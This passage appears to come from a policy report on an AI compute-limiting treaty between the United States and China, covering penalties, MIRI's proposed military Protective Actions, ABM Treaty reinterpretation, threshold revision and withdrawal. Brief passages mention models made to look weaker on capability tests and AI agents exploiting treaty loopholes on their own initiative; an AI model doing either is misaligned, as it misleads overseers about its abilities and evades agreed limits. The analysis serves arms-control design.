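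| Late or wrong declaration | Correction and an extra visit | Permanent sensors at the site |
| Run that a company hid from its government | The government stops the run and shares the records | The company's chips stay off for a fixed period |
| Run that a government hid | Full disclosure, and chips switched off | Loss of chip supply and other sanctions |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | The disputed site shuts down | The same penalties as for a hidden run |

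The chip shutdown could be proportional to the violation. A run of 10^26 operations uses 69 million chip-hours. If the penalty were three times that, a site with 100,000 chips would have to stay off for about 87 days. Inspectors could check an idle site more easily than a working one.

A threefold penalty may not be enough. If inspectors had a 60% chance of detecting a hidden training run, and a detected run had a 50% chance of being punished, the violator would face the penalty only 30% of the time. The penalty would then need to be at least 3.3 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. The gain could also far exceed the value of the computing time, for instance if the model gave its owner a military advantage.

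A version of snapback would reduce delays. Once the secretariat had confirmed an undeclared run with two independent checks, the shutdown would begin after three days unless both governments agreed to waive it. If the accused government still refused to comply, the other could stop declaring its own runs, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend a two-party treaty after a serious breach. This would penalize the accused government, but it would also leave both countries knowing less about each other.

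### Would losing chips hurt enough?

Cutting off chip supplies works slowly, though it is an attractive option because so few companies can make advanced chips. Suppose a country has a million covered chips, loses a fifth of them each year to wear or obsolescence, and needs 100,000 to finish a forbidden training run in a month. A year after a complete embargo began, it would still have 800,000 chips. The embargo would make later runs harder, but it wouldn't stop the run that caused the dispute.

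A chip embargo would also be lopsided, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and China has no comparable supply to withhold from the United States. Beijing could restrict exports of rare earths and other materials, but that would hurt many industries unconnected with AI. Washington already restricts chip sales to China, so an embargo would add little to the pressure on China unless the agreement first relaxed those controls. Relaxing them in stages would give China something to lose, although Washington could not take back chips already exported.

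### MIRI's Protective Actions

The most severe response MIRI proposes is the Protective Action. Under its draft global treaty, a country with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The target could be a country that never joined the treaty.

The draft allows force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the country must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons, name its target and say what would make it stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions, and the treaty's council reviews each action.

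MIRI believes that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, in which case waiting for an ordinary diplomatic process could be worse than a limited attack. Publishing the conditions in advance might also deter a project and make an attack less likely to come as a surprise. Governments that consider the danger much smaller would find the clause reckless.

The safeguards have a large gap, because the attacker decides whether the evidence is good enough and can act before the council's review. Even with the two independent checks described in the previous section, about one confirmed alarm in eight would be false. A government might also claim an emergency to skip the milder steps. The draft says the actions would be self-defence under the UN Charter, but many lawyers would reject that claim where no armed attack had occurred or was imminent.

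The promise not to retaliate would be especially hard to keep. If American missiles hit a Chinese data centre, Chinese leaders would have to decide within hours whether the strike was a limited measure or the start of a war. They might suspect that the United States had used the treaty as cover to cripple a competitor. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and the draft acknowledges that Protective Actions are escalatory. MIRI's later US-China version is vaguer about force, referring only to "other means at their disposal".

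An attack might also fail to solve the problem, because it could stop a training run in progress but could not destroy a finished model that someone had already copied. Inspections may also suffer afterwards, as they did in Iran. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and historians still disagree about whether this delayed an Iraqi bomb or pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger secret programme.

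Force would be disproportionate to most violations of the example agreement. It would be hard to justify bombing a data centre over an undeclared run that would have been lawful if declared. The agreement should not mention force. Both governments would then keep whatever right of self-defence they already have, and neither would have promised to accept an attack on its own territory.

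## How do the rules change meaning, and how can they keep up with the technology?

Instead of breaking a treaty limit, a government can escape it by announcing that the words mean something else, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty in 1985.

Treaties also change when all the parties start to apply them differently. Under the UN Charter, important Security Council decisions need the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. But since the 1940s the Council has let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted that practice in 1971.

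Sometimes the interpretation of a rule stays the same, but technology changes until the rule no longer covers what its drafters intended. Parties can settle a disputed interpretation through talks and record a shared one in a joint statement, but only someone with the right authority can change an outdated number.

### How lawyers read a treaty

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, reprinted in *1969 Vienna Convention* (2017), sets the general rule for interpreting treaties. Readers must interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and later practice that shows such an agreement. Under Article 32, they may use the negotiating record to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning if applying Article 31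 leaves it ambiguous or produces an absurd result.

Practice can change a treaty's meaning only if the parties share an understanding that they know about and accept, so one party's habits are not enough. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this requirement in its *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018). It also found no general acceptance that practice alone can amend a treaty.

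When a treaty is written in two languages, both texts normally have equal authority. If the two texts differed the way the American and Chinese summaries of their AI dialogue did, lawyers would look for a meaning that reconciled them.

The parties to a treaty can clarify its terms jointly, as they did with the ABM Treaty. The treaty restricted equipment "tested in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. The American delegation issued its own definition in April 1972, which *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) lists among the unilateral statements. In November 1978 the Standing Consultative Commission adopted a joint definition, according to NTI's *ABM Treaty*. Neither government could then dismiss the definition as the other side's opinion.

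### One word in the ABM Treaty

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a search for a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its planners were interested in lasers and other weapons based in space. Whether the United States could test them depended on two articles of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) and a statement that the negotiators initialled with it:

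- **Article II** defines an ABM system as one that counters long-range missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- **Article V** bans the development, testing and deployment of systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- **Agreed Statement D** says that if systems "based on other physical principles" appear, limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

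On the traditional reading, "currently" introduces the examples that existed in 1972, so a laser that shoots down missiles is still an ABM system and Article V bans testing one in space. Statement D covers lasers at fixed sites on land, which a country may develop and test but may not deploy without the other country's agreement.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for a broader reading. He thought "currently" confined the definition to the technology of 1972, so Article V did not apply to lasers. Only Statement D mentioned new technologies, and it restricted only their deployment. Sofaer added that Statement D would be redundant if the articles already covered future systems.

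De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, objects that under the reinterpretation, the negotiators would have carefully banned tests of existing technology in space while leaving countries free to test better technology.

National Security Adviser Robert McFarlane announced the broad reading on television on 6 October 1985. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a secret memo to McFarlane the next day, Paul Nitze called the legal question ambiguous but warned that the new approach could backfire. Another agreed statement allowed large radars for tracking objects in space and set no condition on their location. The American complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar depended on reading that statement in light of the whole treaty, so if Washington read single sentences literally, Moscow could do the same to defend the radar.

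Allied governments also objected, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, said the new reading would gut the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*). Within a week Reagan signed a directive, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), that called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrower one for the time being.

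That restraint affected testing. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger complains that engineers had designed one SDI test to intercept its target and then "redesigned" it "to miss".

### What the evidence supported

Later practice favoured the traditional reading. De Tar notes that the US arms control agency had told Congress in yearly statements, including several under Reagan, that the ban covered future technology in space. A Soviet marshal had taken the same position in *Pravda* four months before McFarlane's announcement. Neither country had accused the other of testing such a weapon.

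The negotiating record was less clear. In 1971 the United States wanted to restrict future systems but did not want to reveal its secret research on lasers, so President Nixon instructed the negotiators to avoid discussing such systems in detail. Soviet negotiators were reluctant at first to limit weapons that the Americans would not describe. Sofaer concluded that they never agreed to do so, but Senator Sam Nunn studied the same papers and concluded that they eventually did. Nunn cited a memo, written two days before the signing, in which the American delegation's legal adviser counted future systems as ABM systems.

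De Tar relies heavily on Nunn's account, and much of the record was internal American notes that the Soviets had never seen. Even so, the case for the traditional reading was stronger, because that reading matched the treaty's purpose and what both governments had said for years.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily repeat the original mistake. Neither government would want to describe its laboratories' secret training methods, so both might settle for a vague clause about "future techniques" and argue about it later.

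### The Senate's answer

Sofaer also had to explain what the Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had testified that the treaty barred lasers in space-based ABM systems. Only two senators voted against the treaty, and one of them, James Buckley, objected to that restriction. Sofaer first claimed that the testimony supported the broad reading, then blamed the error on "young lawyers" on his staff.

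Sofaer fell back on a constitutional argument. The administration came to claim that earlier testimony bound a president only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it. Biden and Ritch reply in *The Treaty Power* that the Senate could almost never prove all three, especially on points nobody had debated because they were uncontroversial. Joe Biden, then a senator, led the opposition to Sofaer's doctrine, so the article is a participant's account.

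In 1987 Congress blocked SDI tests that only the broad reading would have allowed. The next year the Senate used the INF Treaty to settle the constitutional question. It attached a condition, known as the Biden Condition, with three main rules:

1. The United States must interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate approved it.
2. That understanding rests on the text first, and then on what the administration formally told the Senate about its meaning.
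3. A president may adopt a different interpretation only with the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol, or through a new law.

The Senate passed the condition by 72 votes to 27 on 26 May 1988. In a letter, Reagan refused to accept that it could change his constitutional powers and warned that a treaty could end up with one meaning abroad and another at home (Reagan Library, 1988). Biden and Ritch counter that the administration never found a real example of this. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in July 1993.

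The condition protects against a president who reinterprets a treaty alone, but it could also obstruct an update that both countries want. Suppose the Senate approved the example agreement on the same terms, after officials had testified that "covered chips" meant a particular list. A later president could not add a new type of chip just by agreeing to it with Beijing. To avoid this problem, officials would need to tell the Senate from the start that the list could change, and how.

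### Faster ways to change a rule

Negotiating each clarification from scratch can take years. The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* notes that the treaty drew no precise line between the two. The United States proposed one in November 1993. The parties argued over the speeds of interceptors and test targets until September 1997, when they signed a set of agreements that never took effect.

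The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a quicker procedure. Its members can tighten the timetable for phasing out a listed chemical through an "adjustment". If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. An adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, without ratification.

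The original Montreal Protocol only required industrialised countries to halve their use of certain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. In 1990, members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Regular reports from scientific and technical panels helped them decide. But members can only make these adjustments for chemicals already on the list. To add hydrofluorocarbons, they had to negotiate an amendment in 2016, which the United States took six years to ratify.

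The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules, the lists of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors may check. A change takes effect without ratification if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, all the members decide together.

Members first used this system to add chemicals in November 2019. After the Salisbury poisoning, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands had proposed adding the nerve agents known as Novichoks, and Russia had made its own proposal. Members adopted both, and the changes took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

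The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon. Adding the new agents to the convention's list of chemicals only brought them under its rules on declarations and inspections. Combining a broad ban with a list that members can change is a sensible model for AI, because an outdated list weakens the checks but does not make the dangerous activity legal.

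### How quickly a compute threshold ages

Twenty months would be too slow for AI. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs only a sixth as much computation each year to train a model of the same ability:

*matching threshold = original threshold ÷ 6^years*

After two years, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, to catch equally capable models. The table also shows how this would affect inspections, assuming the same chip speed as before.

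| Years after the start | Matching threshold | Chips that could reach it in 29 days | Time with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 16,700 | 5 days |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 | 19 hours |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 460 | 3 hours |

By the third year, inspectors would have to watch sites with a few hundred chips, and a large data centre could finish a forbidden run in an afternoon. The estimate averages many ability tests, so progress on a given dangerous skill could be faster or slower. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the matching threshold after two years would be about 1.1 × 10^25.

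The example agreement's threshold of 10^26 operations would be out of date when it was signed, because Anthropic says most of its own 2026 models took less than that to train. Scher and colleagues give even smaller figures for some slightly older models, such as about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model from January 2025. A threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic now recommends, would help, but if progress is sixfold a year, the tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of it.

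Scher and colleagues' own plan also restricts research into better algorithms, the cause of outdated thresholds. The example agreement has no such restriction, so its threshold would become outdated as fast as unrestricted research allows.

Lowering the threshold makes sense if the purpose is to learn about every model above a fixed level of danger. But the two governments in the example mainly want warning of each other's most advanced work. A model that led the field two years ago may no longer surprise anyone, and declaring every copy of it would overwhelm the secretariat with paperwork. To provide the warning they want, each country could declare its ten largest training runs each quarter, as well as any run above the threshold. This rule would keep up with the most advanced work without requiring anyone to forecast efficiency, although it would still miss an advanced model that took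 unusually little computation.

### When does using a model count as training?

Daley points out that a developer can add capabilities without a new training run by giving the model more computation when it is in use. The model can then work longer on a problem, or try many answers and keep the best. A threshold for training runs does not count this extra computation.

The boundary between training and use is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it according to the results. Suppose a laboratory spends:

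- 5 × 10^25 operations on initial training,
- 6 × 10^25 on having the model attempt problems,
- 1 × 10^25 on adjusting it afterwards.

The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the laboratory must declare the run. But its lawyers could argue that attempting problems counts as use rather than training. The total would then be 6 × 10^25, and the laboratory could keep the run secret.

The Vienna rules would probably favour counting everything, because the agreement's purpose is to warn of large training efforts. But if both countries had left out the attempts for two years, and each knew the other was doing so, later practice would support the laboratory. A negotiator could prevent the dispute with one sentence saying that a run includes all computation whose results the developer uses to adjust the model.

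Computation that serves ordinary customers is harder to deal with, because counting it would bring most commercial AI services under the agreement and the records would reveal a lot about each company's business.

### Who gains power from each remedy?

Any method of keeping the agreement current gives somebody more influence over it.

| Remedy | Problem it handles best | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
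| A threshold that falls on a schedule | Steady efficiency gains | Negotiators who set the rate, then whichever government likes the default |
| A technical body that can change definitions | Surprises, such as a new kind of chip | The body's staff and the governments that control it |
| Capability tests | Powerful models from small training runs | Whoever writes and runs the tests |
| AI agents that follow the treaty | Loophole-hunting by AI systems | Developers, and whoever supplies the official reading |

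**Scheduled revision.** The ABM Treaty required a joint review every five years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, a compute threshold revised on that schedule would be almost 8,000 times too high by the time of its first review. With yearly revisions, it would become up to six times too high, and quarterly revisions would keep the error below a factor of 1.6. The threshold could also fall automatically by about 14% a month to match the rate of progress.

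Whether reductions happen by default matters more than how often they happen. If both governments had to approve each reduction, the one with more to hide could block it. If both had to approve any departure from the schedule, the one that wanted more disclosure could block changes, even if the schedule proved too strict. A floor would limit the damage from an overly strict schedule. At a floor of 10^24 operations, which the schedule would reach after about two years and seven months, a site with 1,000 chips would still need 29 days to finish a run that large.

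Article XIV of MIRI's earlier global draft, *If Anyone Builds It*, lets the technical secretariat use a power in Article III to change definitions and methods, with a majority vote of the executive council. Amendments to the main text need every party's acceptance, though a change the council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days. The parties also review the treaty every three years.

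This would be fast, but definitions can matter as much as the main rules. Eight of the council's 15 governments could vote to widen the definition of a restricted chip and bind everyone else. Article XIV reserves "fundamental revisions" of purpose for the amendment procedure but does not specify who decides whether a revision is fundamental. In the US-China version, either government can veto the technical body, which avoids the majority problem but also lets either one keep an outdated definition.

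American courts may also reject changes made after an agreement is signed. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about exemptions for a pesticide, because it worried that doing so would let an international body make American law. Under the example agreement, courts would be more likely to enforce a lowered threshold if Congress had approved the procedure for lowering it, with clear limits, when it approved the agreement.

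A test of what a model can do would catch a dangerous model even if it was trained with very little computation. The test should specify how much computation the model may use while answering, because a model that fails when given a minute to work may pass when given a day.

But a model can be fully tested only after it has been trained, which may be too late for a warning. Developers know their own models best, so they might be able to make one look weaker than it is. A test of cyberattack skills could also give the other country useful information about what the model can do. Tests would therefore work better alongside the threshold than in place of it. A developer could test partly trained models during smaller runs and declare any run in which a model passed an agreed mark.

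*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that obey their users unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Governments could then promise in advance how their agents would behave. One aim is to stop agents from exploiting loopholes, either on a government's orders or on their own initiative. The article acknowledges that technical, legal and political obstacles remain.

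Such an agent would still need an interpretation of the treaty. Suppose a laboratory asks one to start the reinforcement learning run described above without declaring it. The agent could apply the Vienna rules, but the later practice it needed to know about might be in a consultative commission's confidential files. The article also considers treaties with special rules of interpretation and their own arbitration bodies. Whoever controlled the official interpretation could then change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once, without any legislature debating the change.

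The idea is also too narrow for the example agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* concentrates on agents that governments use and sets aside those of private companies, which carry out most large training runs. A laboratory could also give the work to a person or an unrestricted agent. Even an agent that applied the treaty faithfully would not fix an outdated threshold.

### Revision rules for the example agreement

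The two governments could combine the simpler remedies:

- **Threshold.** It starts at 10^25 and falls every quarter at the agreed rate, down to a floor of 10^24. At sixfold progress it would reach the floor after about 15 months. Either government can ask for a slower rate, but both must agree.
- **Definitions.** The text defines a training run broadly and puts the list of covered chips in an annex.
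- **Urgent changes.** The secretariat can add a chip to the list for 90 days. The addition becomes permanent only if both governments approve it.
- **New readings.** A government that wants to interpret a term differently must tell the other 90 days before acting on it. Until they agree, laboratories declare any run that the disputed term might cover.

The rule on new readings would have forced the Reagan administration to consult Moscow before its television announcement. But a government could abuse the rule by inventing a very broad reading to extract information about its rival's smaller runs. To limit this, the secretariat could give a preliminary opinion within two weeks, and laboratories would have to declare the disputed runs only if the secretariat found the broad reading plausible.

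These rules would give the secretariat more influence than the Standing Consultative Commission had, but mostly over temporary changes. The governments would still have to agree on what to do once the threshold reached its floor. Below 10^24, so many ordinary data centres could host a training run that the governments might have to rely on capability tests, or accept that the agreement no longer covered most new models.

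## How do states leave an agreement, and what remains afterwards?

A government that cannot get a rule changed may leave the agreement. If the agreement has many members, the others usually continue without it, but a two-party agreement ends when either party leaves. Withdrawals are uncommon but not extremely rare. In *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of the 5,416 treaties on the UN's register.

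Governments can also let an agreement expire, or suspend it, which means that they stop carrying out its duties while remaining parties.

### "Extraordinary events"

The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests introduced a withdrawal clause that later arms control treaties copied with small changes. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country. It must give notice and usually name the events, but it alone judges whether they are serious enough. The other parties can dispute its reasons but cannot block its exit. Most treaties on other subjects do not require a reason.

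| Agreement | Notice | Reasons required? | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Yes | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Yes | Nobody |
| New START | 3 months | Yes | Nobody |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Yes | United States, 2001 |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Yes | United States, 2019 |
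| Landmine ban | 6 months | Yes | Five European countries, 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Yes | Nobody |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | No | Nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, ending no earlier than December 1936 | No | Japan, 1934 |

All duties continue during the notice period, and a government that leaves remains responsible for breaches it committed before its exit took effect. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a government to revoke its notice until then.

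A notice period gives the other parties time to prepare, but the departing state can use the time too. After Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, its designers spent the next two years planning the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined a random sample of 142 international agreements. According to Helfer's account of their findings, 60% had an exit clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the agreements had only two parties, so the sample is weak evidence about large arms control treaties, which normally include an exit clause. The most common notice periods for withdrawal from treaties in general are six and twelve months.

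### When the text is silent

The parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party can withdraw under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. That party must then give twelve months' notice.

The Vienna Convention's drafters disagreed about which treaties imply a right to leave. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed in 1963 that disarmament treaties should continue indefinitely. The final text doesn't list which kinds of treaty imply the right, but a government would have a weak case for leaving an AI agreement that had no exit clause. In 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving a UN human rights treaty with no such clause. UN officials refused to accept this, and in 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report under the treaty.

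Article 62 also allows a state to leave if circumstances have changed fundamentally. The change must transform the remaining duties, and the original circumstances must have been an essential reason for joining. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that this might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. However, Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, so it would be hard to invoke if negotiators had discussed this possibility.

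Suspending an agreement is just as contentious as leaving it. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it cited the Vienna Convention. According to Fella and colleagues, the United States considered the suspension a violation because the treaty did not provide for it. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the landmine ban, which prevents a withdrawal from taking effect while the departing country is at war. Some members objected that this treaty did not allow suspension either.

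### Why governments left

| Exit | Main reasons given | Monitoring left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003 | American hostility and pressure from the IAEA | Satellites, and inspectors at one complex from 2007 to 2009 |
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2002 | Missile threats from other countries | Satellites, and START I inspections until 2009 |
| United States, Iran nuclear deal, 2018 | Temporary limits that ignored missiles | IAEA inspections, with less access from 2021 |
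| United States, INF Treaty, 2019 | A Russian violation | Satellites |
| Russia, New START, suspended 2023, expired 2026 | American support for Ukraine | Satellites and notices of missile launches |
| Five European countries, landmine ban, 2025-26 | The threat from Russia | The ban had no routine inspections to lose |

North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, weeks after the IAEA had demanded a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites. Samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea halted its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two promised power reactors. Helfer notes that governments sometimes use the threat of exit to bargain. The United States did so when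 it left the UN's labour and cultural organisations and later rejoined.

The freeze collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea sent the inspectors home, then announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun ten years earlier. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice, which is different from suspending it and resuming it a decade later. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal, but their legal objection did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

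The United States left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of cheating. It wanted defences against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea. In January 2000 the Clinton administration had offered Russia an amendment that would have permitted an interceptor site in Alaska, but the two governments never agreed to amend the treaty. According to NTI, Pentagon reviewers found in July 2001 that planned tests could violate the treaty, and officials said they would postpone or change the tests if necessary. President Bush gave notice of withdrawal that December.

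Russia reacted mildly at first. President Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but no threat to Russian security, and the two countries signed another nuclear arms treaty before the notice period ended. But Russia abandoned START II the day after the withdrawal took effect.

Countries outside the agreements also helped to end the INF Treaty and weaken the landmine ban. American officials objected to Russia's 9M729 missile and also complained that the INF Treaty did not bind China, which had many missiles of the banned ranges. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine ban because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined, and none of them disputed another member's compliance.

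The Iran nuclear deal collapsed because of a change of government in Washington. It had no withdrawal clause because it was a political commitment. In May 2018 President Trump ended American participation and began restoring sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then exceeded them in steps.

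### Monitoring that outlived the agreement

Monitoring lasted longest where another agreement also provided for it. Inspectors stayed in Iran after 2018 because the Non-Proliferation Treaty still required Iran to admit them. American inspectors kept visiting Russian missile bases after the ABM Treaty ended because START I gave them the right to do so.

New START had no such backup. Its inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed. In late 2025 Fella and colleagues wrote that the United States and Russia were still thought to be observing its numerical limits. Russia had offered to keep to those limits for a year after the treaty expired, without monitoring. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like "a good idea", but by December 2025 the United States had not formally replied. The treaty expired in February 2026, so neither country has a right under it to inspect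 the other's nuclear bases.

Inspections can also end well before an agreement does. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras weeks before announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The INF Treaty's inspections stopped 18 years before the treaty did, which was planned and harmless at the time. But if a government suddenly turned away data-centre inspectors, its partner would be wise to prepare for it to leave the agreement.

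### How quickly can a country use its new freedom?

The danger after an exit depends largely on what the departing country has kept. Finland had destroyed about a million landmines under the ban and needed to acquire new ones. North Korea still had a reactor and spent fuel, but took almost four years after leaving to test a bomb. The United States had a naval cruise missile it could adapt, and tested a previously banned version only 16 days after the INF Treaty ended.

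A country leaving the example agreement would be closer to the American position in 2019. It would have chips running, engineers at work, and laboratories with recent experience of large training runs. With 100,000 chips, it could complete a secret run of 10^26 operations within a month of leaving, and the other country would no longer receive notice.

The final chip count would be useful only for a while. If it showed a million chips and the country added 30% more over the next year without reporting them, the 300,000 new chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 10 days.

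### Finke's plan for loosening limits

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, studies an agreement that caps the computation used for training AI. Finke separates a *relaxation condition*, which allows the cap to rise, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement. The distinction matters because governments might want to permit somewhat larger runs once safety research had improved, while keeping inspections and a higher cap. None of the past treaties Finke surveys defines success and ends once the parties achieve it.

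Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy.** Does the condition show whether AI development has become safe enough, even when companies are trying to satisfy it for profit?
2. **Sovereignty.** Does it leave governments a plausible way out if their assessment changes?
3. **Verifiability.** Can everyone tell when it has been met?
4. **Precedent.** Has something similar worked in earlier agreements?

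No option does well on all four, as a selection of Finke's ratings shows.

| Condition for loosening the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | Medium | High | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and preparations improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

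A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could spend the final year preparing for a burst of training. If an incident could extend the cap, someone who wanted to keep it could stage one. Making the end of the cap depend on a joint project would give great influence to any country whose membership was essential. Progress in safety comes closest to the cap's purpose, but experts disagree on how much would be enough.

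Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions. If the parties cannot accept its proposals within the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. In Finke's version, the limits would apply from the start and the organisation would work out when to relax them.

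The weak point is that the cap expires unless the members agree to extend it, so a government that wants it gone can reject every proposal and wait. Finke suggests that a subset of the members could approve the next phase, but in a two-party agreement that subset would be a single government.

### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke also recommends that any member be able to leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. If a member gave notice as soon as construction started, it would be free to exceed the cap when the data centre opened.

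Four months is therefore the longest notice period that works in this scenario, and only if the member detects the construction immediately. If detection took two months, the outsider could operate for two months before the member's withdrawal took effect, which is enough time for two runs of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips. Finke acknowledges that construction could get faster and that good monitoring of outsiders would change the calculation.

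The example agreement allows declared runs of any size, so neither country would have to leave to keep up with an outsider. Notice of withdrawal would mainly protect the country left behind, giving it time to replace the lost records with its own intelligence and perhaps to add computing capacity. The departing country would already have its data centres, so construction times would not slow it down.

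The same construction data can be used to estimate how much notice the country left behind needs. Finke puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months, so if that country might have to build one in response, it needs about a year's notice. A year would also be closer to normal practice, since four months is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

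A longer notice period would still depend on the departing government's willingness to wait. Russia gave no notice before suspending New START, and North Korea gave one day's notice before its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was to take effect. The most practical incentive to wait would be reciprocity, because a government that stopped declaring its training runs before the period ended would immediately stop receiving notice of its rival's.

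### Should leaving be easy or hard?

Governments are more willing to join an agreement if they can leave it. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* describes an exit clause as insurance against a change in circumstances or the departure of other members. The 2020 paper also gives the argument for a long notice period, which can work alongside an exit clause by making it harder for a member to leave suddenly and take advantage of the rest.

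But making it easy to leave an agreement can lead states to commit to less in the first place. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* presents an economic model in which governments cooperate less at the start when one of them might later leave. Even so, the best agreement in the model always leaves some chance of exit. A government that expected its partner to leave an AI agreement within two years would hesitate to open its laboratories' records, because the partner would keep what it had learned.

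A lawful exit can also harm a country's relations with the remaining members. Political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that other members of a treaty later ratify fewer agreements with a country that withdraws. This may deter a government that wants many future deals, but probably not one that expects a decisive lead from AI.

How a state approves an agreement may also affect how long it lasts. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) finds that US treaties approved by the Senate last longer than agreements approved by ordinary majorities in Congress. But presidents may choose the Senate route for commitments with firmer support, so sending a weakly supported AI deal to the Senate would not necessarily make it last.

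The arms control record gives little reason to fear short withdrawal notice periods by themselves. No country has left the chemical or biological weapons conventions, although each requires only about three months' notice. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice and lasted 30 years. Governments stayed while membership suited them, and a longer notice period would probably not have kept North Korea in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

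### MIRI's demanding exit terms

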